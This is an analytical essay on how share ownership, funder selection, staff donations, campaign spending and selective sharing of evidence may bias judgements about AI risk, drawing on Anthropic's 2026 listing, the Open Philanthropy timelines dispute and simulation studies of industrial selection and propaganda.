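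The basic effect of taking a side has replicated fairly well. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues found it among students at several universities and among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. Moore and colleagues found it in both of their negotiation experiments. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, describe earlier research as showing that lawyers and law students who represent a client are, on average, prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness. Several of these studies share authors, and most used small samples, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The experiments also lasted about an hour, so they are a rough guide to the judgement of someone who has held shares in an employer for five years.

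### What a $4 million holding puts at stake

An employee who owns $4 million in shares may have to judge whether a newly discovered risk is serious enough to publish. If she expects publication to cut the share price by 5%, judging the risk serious enough would mean an expected loss of $200,000 for her.

How much this should sway her depends on what else she cares about. Suppose she would give up $1 million to expose a real danger, and would find a false alarm as bad as losing $250,000. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, and she ignores her shares, she should publish when

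*p* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $250,000,

which means when *p* is above 20%. Her shares fall whether or not the danger is real, so counting them adds $200,000 to the right-hand side and raises the threshold to 36%. A risk that she thinks is 30% likely to be real would now go unpublished.

If she cares a hundred times as much about both outcomes, the threshold moves only from 20% to 20.16%. Shares should therefore matter more in decisions about ordinary product flaws than in those she thinks could affect millions of lives.

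Someone who did this calculation openly would behave that way. Motivated reasoning could instead change *p*. If she persuades herself that *p* is 15% rather than 40%, she won't publish at either threshold, and she can truthfully say she never thought about the money.

The form of her pay also matters. Unvested shares are ones that the company has promised but will hand over only if she stays.

| Form of pay | If the share price falls 5% | If she loses her job |
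|---|---|---|
| Salary | No immediate loss | Her pay stops until she finds other work |
| $4 million in vested shares | She loses $200,000 | She keeps the shares |
| $4 million in unvested shares | She loses $200,000, if she stays long enough to receive them | She loses all $4 million |
| $4 million in vested shares, irrevocably pledged to charity | The charity loses $200,000 | The charity keeps its claim |

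Unvested shares create the strongest pressure because their value to her depends on her manager's goodwill as well as on the market. If publishing also carries a 10% chance of dismissal, her average loss on vested shares is still $200,000, but on unvested shares it rises to $580,000. The same chance of dismissal also costs her an average of $20,000 in salary if she earns $400,000 a year and would need six months to find another job. A pledge to charity removes her personal loss, although she may still care a great deal about what the charity could do with the money.

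These incentives don't determine what a particular person will do. Kokotajlo was ready to give up equity worth most of his family's wealth to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The $81 billion offering, priced at $83 a share, valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that staff and others could still claim, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion by the end of the first day. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November and that it had more than 5,000 staff.

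A fall in the company's value from $1.76 trillion to $1 trillion would reduce a $4 million holding to about $2.3 million. The employee in the example can do little about a general sell-off in technology shares, but she can avoid an extra 5% loss, or $200,000, by deciding that the risk isn't worth publishing. Market swings don't make that loss any smaller on average, so she still has an incentive to avoid it, even though people sometimes argue that share prices are too noisy to influence anyone's research.

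Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results. Before Anthropic enlarged the offering, Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculated from the prospectus that employees, directors and some other holders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the issue price. After those two opportunities, most staff can sell only through a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between setting up the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees.

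Someone with $4 million at the issue price could therefore have sold $400,000 immediately and could sell $1.4 million after the first results, but can sell the remaining $2.2 million only through a plan. These rules make insider trading harder, since an employee who finds a dangerous flaw can't quickly sell before the public hears of it. They also stop the employee from selling all the shares before judging how serious the flaw is. If a sale is already scheduled for next month, publishing after it would save the employee money, so they may be tempted to delay a finding rather than bury it. But a risk assessor could also use a plan to sell steadily and greatly reduce their stake.

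The seven co-founders face a stricter limit and can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that they have said they will give away 80% of their equity and that the company has pledged 5% of its shares. The founders' pledge greatly reduces their personal stake but still leaves it large. A founder with $10 billion in shares would keep $2 billion, and a 5% fall in the price would reduce that by $100 million.

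Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. Hiring thousands of people could weaken a company's culture even if nobody owned shares, so these accounts can't show whether equity affected anyone's judgement.

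### Should people who assess risk hold shares?

Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team studying how advanced AI might affect the world. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and write the specification of how it should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also worried that his colleagues and pay there could distort his views.

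Carlsmith had taken some precautions against distorted incentives, though he accepted that some risk would remain. Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write about anything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He had already published many of his main views and planned to stay in touch with people who held different ones. He would also try to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments modest enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic, or cope with a fall in the value of its shares and his other AI investments.

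Adam Scholl thought this was not enough. A year earlier, in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Scholl, 2024), he had pointed out that nearly everyone at AI companies, including the people who decide whether a model is safe to release, receives much of their pay in shares. Those shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so the people responsible for raising the alarm would lose money by doing so. He now asked Carlsmith why someone in his position was comfortable accepting equity at all.

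Whether raising an alarm would lower the share price depends on what the alarm is about. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors still wanted several times as many shares as were available. Broad warnings about the future may even make a company's products sound more powerful. A finding that the next model is too dangerous to sell, the kind Scholl was worried about, would probably be much more costly.

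Paying risk assessors in cash would remove their direct interest in the share price but not, as Carlsmith noted in his reply, their fear of annoying the people who pay them. Commenters on Scholl's post also questioned whether the companies had enough cash. This seems a serious objection to paying everyone in cash, since Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 but an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion excluding stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Paying only senior safety staff and testers in cash would cost far less, and Anthropic has since raised about $79 billion from its share of the public offering. Another commenter suggested "windfall equity" that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. This would reward the right outcome, but somebody would have to decide when it had been achieved.

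Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing shares would remove much of it. He thought it was greatest for company leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, and he also valued financial security, freedom in his career and the ability to help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep discussing the question, and sell them or give them up if he later concluded he should.

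This answer is unusually frank about self-interest, but it leaves the shareholder to judge whether the shares have become a problem. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments were bad at that kind of self-assessment. His published record is a better safeguard, because other people can compare what he writes later with what he wrote before he had a financial stake. He also raised a good objection to asking safety staff to accept less pay. Many capable researchers care about both safety and money, and a large pay cut would push some of them into other jobs at the same companies. Losing them from safety work could do more harm than the shares. Replacing the shares with cash of equal value would avoid that loss.

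An Anthropic employee who owned equity gave a more confident defence in the discussion under Carlsmith's post. The employee had legally pledged half of this equity to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. Colleagues with far more money wanted to support similar causes, so even without personal shares the employee would have had "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" for the company to succeed commercially.

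The arithmetic is plausible. If colleagues will give $10 billion to causes an employee favours, the employee's own $2 million adds 0.02% to that. But the argument applies only to money people give away. An employee who keeps the other $2 million still loses $100,000 when the share price falls 5%.

It also reveals a larger conflict of interest than the one being dismissed. Someone who badly wants the $10 billion in donations to happen has a reason to protect Anthropic's value, even if they own no shares. So does anyone outside the company who hopes to receive the money. Anthropic's donation matching increases the sum at stake. The employee said the company gives three dollars for each dollar that early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. If the matching gift also comes in shares, a $2 million pledge becomes $8 million for charity, and a 5% fall in the share price costs the charities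 $400,000.

The employee also said that they had argued inside Anthropic for commercially costly steps and could not remember ever thinking about their equity while doing so. They added that if equity really steered them, they would put more effort into reducing their taxes. A commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. Babcock and colleagues' participants also thought they were immune to bias, so introspection should count for little here. The point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns behaviour, but a person who is careless about taxes can still be reluctant to believe that their employer's product is dangerous.

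The employee was more worried about social surroundings, and guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects people's views on AI at least ten times as much as equity does. The experiments offer some support, since agents with no financial interest in the outcome were still biased. Nobody has measured the ratio, though, and a smaller bias can still be worth removing if that takes little effort. On the forum LessWrong, habryka and TurnTrout separately discussed how to remove the bias from holding Google shares. TurnTrout, a safety researcher about to join Google DeepMind, wanted to decide clearly, without wondering whether a risky choice would pay better. Habryka argued that changing someone's social environment might take 200 hours, whereas fixing their financial incentives might take 20.

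Even that proved difficult. The two discussed selling contracts for the future shares, betting against Google's stock, and using options to lock in its current price. Then TurnTrout's employment contract arrived, with language about a ban on employees hedging Google stock, which seemed to rule out most of these ideas. TurnTrout could still sell each batch of shares as soon as it vested, or promise any gains to charity, but neither would fully protect against changes in the value of unvested shares.

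A Google executive who works on safety said they almost never thought about the share price during normal work, except when it came to public communication. They explained that a careless remark could cause a scandal and hurt the stock, but no talk could be good enough to raise it.

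## Which people and projects get funded

A foundation can create a selection effect simply by funding people who hold one view more often than people who hold another.

Suppose 100 people forecast when AGI will arrive. Fifty expect it around 2030 and fifty around 2050, so their average is 2040. A foundation then funds 30 people from the early group and 10 from the late group. The average forecast among the people it funds is 2035, five years earlier than the average for all 100. This could happen without the money changing anyone's forecast.

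The skew depends on the ratio between the two rates, so a foundation that funded only 6% of early applicants and 2% of the others would also fund a group that is 75% early. The skew can grow over time because funded researchers hire assistants and teach students. If the next applicants resemble the funded group and the foundation keeps the same ratio, the second funded group will be 90% early.

A foundation may fund mostly people who expect AGI soon because it likes urgent projects, which those people are more likely to propose, even if it has no preference about timelines. Selection can also make a group more accurate, since a funder should prefer people who expect AGI soon if they have better forecasting records. When most of a funded group shares one view, that is a good reason to ask how the funder chose its members, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

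### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, by the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017), describes how this happened in medicine. Around 1980, heart specialists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. A group at Harvard wanted to test whether the drugs helped patients live longer, which would take years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the second approach, and it gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

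Morganroth favoured the quick method before any company paid him, and he didn't change his views afterwards. Companies cancelled their contracts with another enthusiast, Robert Winkle, after he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Holman and Bruner accept that some of the researchers had conflicts of interest but argue that selection mattered more.

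To show that selection alone could be enough, they simulated a community of 20 scientists whom money cannot influence. Each scientist chooses between giving patients a drug, which works 45% of the time, and withholding it, which works 50% of the time. In each round, each scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials of the option they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

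The scientists also use different methods, so the same drug looks more effective in some scientists' studies than in others. The simulation draws each scientist's success rate with the drug, *b*ᵢ, from a normal distribution centred on the true rate, *b* = 45%. A scientist who counts every suppressed irregular beat as a success might record 52%.

A company funds any scientist for whom

*b*ᵢ > *b* + *T*.

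With *T* set at 3 percentage points, it funds every scientist whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. The money's only effect is that these scientists run 20 or 100 more trials per round.

In each round there is also a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. A newcomer then takes the open place and copies an existing scientist's method, more likely that of someone who runs more trials. Suppose everyone runs 75 trials and the company pays four of the 20 scientists to run another 100 each. If an unfunded scientist leaves, the newcomer has a 38% chance of copying one of those four, up from 21% without the funding.

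The more the company spent, the fewer scientists ended up choosing the better option. Its spending had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company could not then select scientists by their methods. Variety in methods did some harm even without a company, since a few methods that made the worse option look good could mislead the whole group.

Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that funds any scientist who runs more than 75 trials. A scientist who runs 60 trials can qualify if the company pays for 20 more, so public money tends to go to scientists the company already funds. Adding the agency made the community less accurate. When the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants, its money made the community considerably more accurate.

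The simulated scientists are honest, but they take every colleague's results at face value and never ask whether a method is sound. Real heart specialists, however, eventually ran the trial that settled the question, and several who had taken industry money played leading roles in it.

The company also knows each scientist's bias in advance, which is unrealistic. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that this assumption was producing the result. They built a version with 100 scientists and 400 rounds, in which the company starts without knowing the scientists' biases and learns whom to fund from the results it gets. The company could still stop the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and this was easier when their methods varied more.

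They also added a second funder that chose scientists at random, which largely counteracted the company's influence. Real grant lotteries usually screen applications for quality before the draw. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not compare random funding with funding on merit in their own simulation, so they say only that lotteries are worth exploring. Neither simulation measures how much industrial selection happens in any actual field.

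AI forecasting has the variety of methods that selection requires, but unlike the simulations, which have one company with one product, it has several funders with opposing interests.

Funders can also choose which questions to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* gives the example of Coca-Cola, which pays for research linking obesity to a lack of exercise. The paper calls this "industrial distraction" because such studies can be sound and important yet still draw attention away from the product. An AI company could similarly fund excellent work on how people misuse chatbots and none on how the company designs them. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) point out in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* that producing more favourable results in this way also gives a funder more of them to publicise.

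Companies are paying for a lot of research on AI's effects. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Even if the economists are free to publish all their findings, it will still matter who chooses them and their questions.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has funded AI safety work since before OpenAI was founded, so people seeking grants have long had reason to care what its staff believe.

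In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, drafted a report on when AI would transform the economy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, allowed for better methods to reduce that amount over time, and worked out when somebody could afford it. Her starting estimates came from biology. One, based on the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, implied about 10²⁸ operations. Another, based on the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution, implied about 10⁴¹, ten trillion times as many. After weighing six such estimates, Cotra got a median date of about 2050.

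Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI and has received money from Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited people to correct his account of the funder's history. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money where it does the most good, had put AI's arrival too far in the future and underestimated its dangers, and that these beliefs had controlled who got funding. He cited Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%.

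In a later reply, Yudkowsky accepted that the staff had been earnest but called their conclusions "ultimately self-serving". He said they had not realised how hard it is to keep "what plays well with our funders and friends" from influencing one's beliefs. He was accusing them of motivated reasoning and suggesting that their beliefs then affected which researchers could make a living. Yudkowsky has a stake in this history too, since he says staff told him that such views would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

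Open Philanthropy probably held roughly the views he described. A researcher who had worked at a centre it funded wrote in the post's LessWrong discussion that a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised its position around 2020. The person who oversaw its AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, pointed to his writing from 2021, in which he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. He now thinks it will more likely than not arrive by about 2031.

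The philosopher William MacAskill had the impression that people close to the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to the funder said they took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so publicly, because they feared others would hear that AI was important, but not that it was dangerous, and rush to build it. A recollection from seven years earlier is weak evidence, but if it is right, people close to the funder had a strategic reason to keep quiet that had nothing to do with pleasing donors.

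Toby Ord had better records, from 2017, when he asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to plot the probability of AGI by each future year without seeing one another's answers. Ord's reply listed the eight median dates, including his own, as 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle date, 2034, was then only 17 years away. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that effective altruists in Oxford held uniformly late timelines. It is much weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy, because the eight worked at the institute and did not control the funder's grants.

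A funder may favor grants that would help if AGI comes early, even if its median date is later. Suppose it sees a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, but thinks a grant would do five times as much good in that case as in any other. More than half of the grant's expected benefit then comes from the early case. One commenter argued that Open Philanthropy reasoned this way, and that most of its AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than those Yudkowsky described. As evidence, the commenter cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that a greater than 10% chance of AGI within 20 years was an important reason to make AI a priority.

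Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He replied that when funders think the danger is distant and pay for papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. That may be true, but he had originally asked whether anyone with shorter timelines had influenced the grants. The 2016 essay is fairly strong evidence that the possibility of early AGI influenced them.

Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers had told the funder what it wanted to hear. He attributed this to a mixture of selection effects and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", and had no estimate of how much each contributed. The former grantee remembered an Open Philanthropy employee refusing to share an opinion because they didn't want grantees to adopt it. The grantee found this frustrating, but it suggests that staff were trying to prevent what Yudkowsky described. Staff who keep their opinions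 private can still choose grantees who already agree with them.

One of Yudkowsky's examples counted against his argument. He said that a funder could hire superforecasters who would give AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did win gold by then. A commenter replied that superforecasters asked in 2022 had expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra's report had predicted $1 billion runs by 2025. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted faster progress than these superforecasters did. Another commenter checked the source and found that the superforecasters had given AI at least a 5% chance of gold by 2025.

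Yudkowsky partly conceded, but suggested that forecasters might have guessed which kind of disagreement the funder would welcome. He pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays challenging its views on AI, and gave them to people who were less worried than it was. In the discussion under *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, someone replying for the funder said this should surprise nobody, since it had asked for challenges. That explains why the winners disagreed with the funder, but not why they all disagreed in the same direction, since an essay predicting earlier AGI would also have challenged its views. Yet if agreement and disagreement both count as evidence of flattery, it is hard to see how the funder could have cleared itself.

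Yudkowsky's case is weakest on motive. If Cotra's colleagues had wanted to persuade a donor to spend more on AI, an earlier date would have been more persuasive. A date around 2050 might have sounded more respectable to academics, which fits the "friends" part of the accusation, but nobody in the discussion gave evidence that this affected her estimate.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who disagreed with parts of the reports when they came out, saw them as "earnest attempts" to work out the truth and let others respond. Publishing the reasoning let people test it. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the assumptions he disagreed with and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why forecasters didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed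 that people often adjust models to fit what they already think. According to *Where AI forecasting stands today*, outside experts also reviewed the funder's reports, but no expert consensus supported the overall conclusions.

It is also too early to say that Cotra's date was wrong. She was predicting software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, at 20% or 30% a year. Matthew Barnett pointed this out in the thread and put his own median for that event at about 2045. Someone could expect AI to outperform most professionals by 2030 and still think her estimate reasonable.

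### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

Much of the money for AI safety may soon come from people who got rich at an AI company. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and that share was worth $112 billion at the price of the public offering, according to KSL.com's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). In March 2026, when the company was worth about a quarter as much, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away.

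Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic's stock market filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The founders therefore keep more of a personal stake than they would under a binding promise. The value of the gifts also depends on the share price, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

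Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so nobody yet knows where the money will go. Global health and animal welfare will probably get a lot of it. But AI safety is a small field, and 1% of the founders' pledge would be more than 20 times what Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI since 2022.

A few advisers could guide many of these donations. Coefficient Giving now invites outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar help. These groups have close ties to effective altruism, as do many people at Anthropic. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

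Some likely recipients may have to judge Anthropic's work. The company's safety policy recommends that AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires these bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works there and led the writing of the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer such as METR could then depend on donations from Anthropic's shareholders, even if it took no money from the company and owned none of its shares.

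In March 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that donations from people made rich by AI companies could weaken oversight of Anthropic even if everyone involved meant well. Effective altruism encouraged people to work on AI safety, and some of them joined AI companies and became wealthy. They now give to causes they believe in, including the groups that check on those companies. Donors who work together and share advisers may favour groups whose findings help Anthropic operate more safely over groups that want it to stop, and the groups that want it to stop could shrink without any donor threatening them.

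The essay's test for capture was whether dependence on a funder makes an organisation less able to publish findings that would hurt that funder, even if it has no such findings now. For example, a nonprofit with a $10 million budget might get $4 million of it from Anthropic staff, and could lose a fifth of its budget if it offended half of those donors. Its director would have to consider that risk when deciding how many people to hire, even if they never thought about it when editing a report.

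The essay conceded that thousands of Anthropic employees with different opinions, some of them critical of the company, may not act as a bloc, but it argued that the effect requires only a shared tendency. One commenter added that selection begins earlier, when Anthropic hires people who already believe in its work, and the author agreed.

The essay made three predictions for the next five years. Wealth from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits. Funding for organisations that recommend binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than average. METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR raised substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry. The author promised to admit being wrong if sources outside the industry supplied more than half of the field's money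 and the field's findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

These predictions are useful, but they don't test the whole argument. The first measures dependence and could come true even if no recipient became more timid. The second could come true because groups that want strict limits do worse work or ask for less money, and the essay noted that METR might thrive or struggle for unrelated reasons. The condition for admitting error is also hard to meet, since legislators might ignore an excellent and independent report. Nobody had a reliable figure for Anthropic's current share of the field's funding, which would make any change hard to measure.

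The essay also named several things that could prevent the problem. Governments are spending more on AI safety, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the offices that enforce the European Union's AI Act. Foundations with no roots in effective altruism, including Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund the field. Grant-makers such as Coefficient Giving may have conflict-of-interest rules that keep donors' interests from affecting grants, though the author did not know what those rules were.

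Some people think the bias already exists. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving has said of its refusals in general that most outside guesses about the reasons are wrong, and that it often turns down work it considers important. A single refusal can't establish whether funding decisions are biased. A list of comparable applications and the decisions on them would be much better evidence, but funders rarely publish one.

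### Money behind journalism and campaigns

Elmore's accusation appeared in Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, publishes Transformer. Tarbell has also received money from Longview Philanthropy, one of the advisers likely to handle donations from Anthropic staff. The article disclosed all of this beside the relevant passages.

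Transformer has printed an attack on its main funder, which is some evidence that its editors are free to criticise that funder. But readers can't tell from this which articles the editors decided not to commission, or which publications never found a funder. Readers may also overestimate how much independent support a claim has. If Transformer cites data from Epoch AI and quotes a researcher on a Coefficient Giving grant, the same donor has supported all three. They may all be right, but they are more likely to share a mistake than three groups with separate funders.

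AI companies and investors also fund campaigns about how governments should regulate AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, and in July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. Anthropic said the gifts would help raise awareness of policies such as mandatory testing of the most dangerous models and tighter controls on chip exports. Anthropic would also have to obey such rules, but smaller competitors might find them harder to afford.

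The two accounts of the first gift differ on whether it could help candidates. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes the recipient as a group backing congressional candidates who favour safety rules. Anthropic says neither gift can be used to influence an election. Both could be accurate, because the group can support candidates with money from other donors. A restricted gift can also free up some of that money by paying for educational work the group would otherwise have funded itself, but neither account shows whether that happened.

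Leading the Future, a political committee backed by billionaires, is on the other side. Bloomberg Law reported in February that the committee planned to spend $125 million during 2026 to elect members of Congress who support lighter regulation of AI. That is about three times the $40 million Anthropic has given to Public First Action, though the larger figure is a committee's planned spending for the year and the smaller one is a single donor's gifts to one group.

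Campaign money can change Congress in the same way that grants can change a field, by helping people who already hold certain views. A candidate whom Leading the Future supports may have opposed AI regulation for years, and a candidate who wants safety rules may have wanted them long before any company took an interest.

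## Honest researchers and filtered evidence

Seeing a skewed sample of the evidence can lead people to believe what an AI company would like them to believe, even if they have never taken money from an AI company, own no shares in one and don't want a job there.

Suppose researchers have run ten studies of whether an AI tool makes programmers faster, and a reader starts with even odds that it does. The strength of each study is its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Five studies favour the tool, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and five count against it, each with a ratio of 1/2. A reader who sees all ten multiplies the starting odds by every ratio:

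1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1.

The odds are still even. But if an enthusiastic friend forwards only the five favourable studies, the reader gets

1 × 2⁵ = 32,

or odds of 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. All five studies are real, and the reader has done the arithmetic correctly.

The reader's mistake was to treat the five studies as if they had been chosen at random. A reader who knew that the friend had picked every favourable study out of ten would infer that the other five were unfavourable and return to even odds. If the friend had picked them out of six, the same five studies would justify odds of 16 to 1. The reader therefore needs to know how many studies the friend looked through, which people rarely mention when they share studies.

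Favourable studies will usually exist even if the tool is useless. A study has likelihood ratios of 2 and 1/2 if it favours a claim two-thirds of the time when the claim is true and one-third of the time when it is false. On average, ten such studies of a false claim will produce about three favourable ones, enough for odds of 8 to 1, and thirty will produce about ten, enough for 1,024 to 1.

### A model of selective sharing

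The philosophers Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner simulated this problem on a computer in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, taking the idea from the tobacco industry. In December 1953, after a study showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to respond with science of their own choosing. In 1954 their new research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers, promoting findings that suited the industry and questioning the rest.

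Selective sharing means passing on true findings that favour one conclusion and leaving out the others. The tobacco companies could do this with research they had not paid for. They also funded new studies and published only the helpful ones, a practice the philosophers call biased production.

The simulated scientists choose between two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but for all the scientists know it might work only 45% of the time. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. As in Holman and Bruner's simulation, the scientists try whichever option they currently think is better, then update on their own results and those of their colleagues. Those who stick with A learn nothing new about B. With these success rates, a trial of B has a likelihood ratio of

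(0.55 / 0.45)^(successes − failures),

so each extra success multiplies the odds that B is better by about 1.22, and each extra failure divides them by the same amount.

Policymakers in the model run no trials. They start out sceptical of B, with 25% confidence in it on average, and each listens to some of the scientists. A propagandist who wants them to prefer A can see every scientist's results, and in each round sends all the policymakers only the trials in which B happened to fail more often than it succeeded.

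A rough calculation shows how this can work. Suppose 20 scientists each try B on ten patients. On average, each records one more success than failures, but about 26% of them see more failures than successes by chance. The propagandist therefore has about five trials to share, with a combined total of about 16 more failures than successes. If a policymaker listens to ten of the scientists, they report about ten more successes than failures in total, while the propagandist reports about 16 more failures than successes. On average, each round makes her more confident in the worse treatment. She would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth on average.

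The simulations gave the same result. Policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists when there was no propagandist, but when there was one, they often became almost certain that A was better, even as the scientists all correctly settled on B.

Part of this effect comes from double counting, because a policymaker can hear about the same failed trial from a scientist and again from the propagandist. The philosophers defend this feature by arguing that repetition makes evidence more persuasive in real life. When they removed it, the propagandist became weaker but the overall pattern remained. In the calculation above, if each trial were counted once, the policymaker would need to hear from only nine scientists.

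Larger trials protect policymakers better. With ten patients per trial, 26% of results favor the worse treatment. With 100 patients, about 13% do, and with 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand do, so the propagandist has almost nothing to share. A bigger difference between the treatments also helps. Adding scientists often doesn't help if each policymaker still listens to the same number of them, because the extra scientists produce more results that are misleading by chance, which the propagandist can pass on. A long scientific debate can also make matters worse, because a propagandist who is already winning gets more chances to persuade people.

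A propagandist who pays for trials should make them as small as possible. One trial of B on 1,000 patients would almost certainly show that it works, which leaves the propagandist nothing useful to publish. A thousand trials on one patient each would produce about 450 failures, which the propagandist could publish while hiding the rest. No journal would print 450 such studies, but for the same reason fifty studies of 20 people would serve the propagandist better than a single large one. Funding research is also expensive, and people may distrust the results because of who paid. Sharing other people's findings is cheaper and harder to detect, and the philosophers conclude that it often works better when a field is large and its studies are small.

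Evidence can mislead people even when the person choosing it means well. The philosophers replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but fair reporting never made them more accurate, and they often moved more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random or reported everything.

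The simulated policymakers are naive, because they take the propagandist's messages at face value even though all of them point the same way. A real official would probably discount what a tobacco lobbyist sent. The model is more realistic when the source is someone people don't see as an advocate, such as a friend, a journalist or a respected scientist. The philosophers rely on historical records to show what happened with tobacco, and use the model only to argue that the strategy could have worked as historians describe.

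### What only the companies can see

AI companies have unreleased models, failed experiments and records of how people use their products. Outsiders mostly learn about these when a company decides to tell them.

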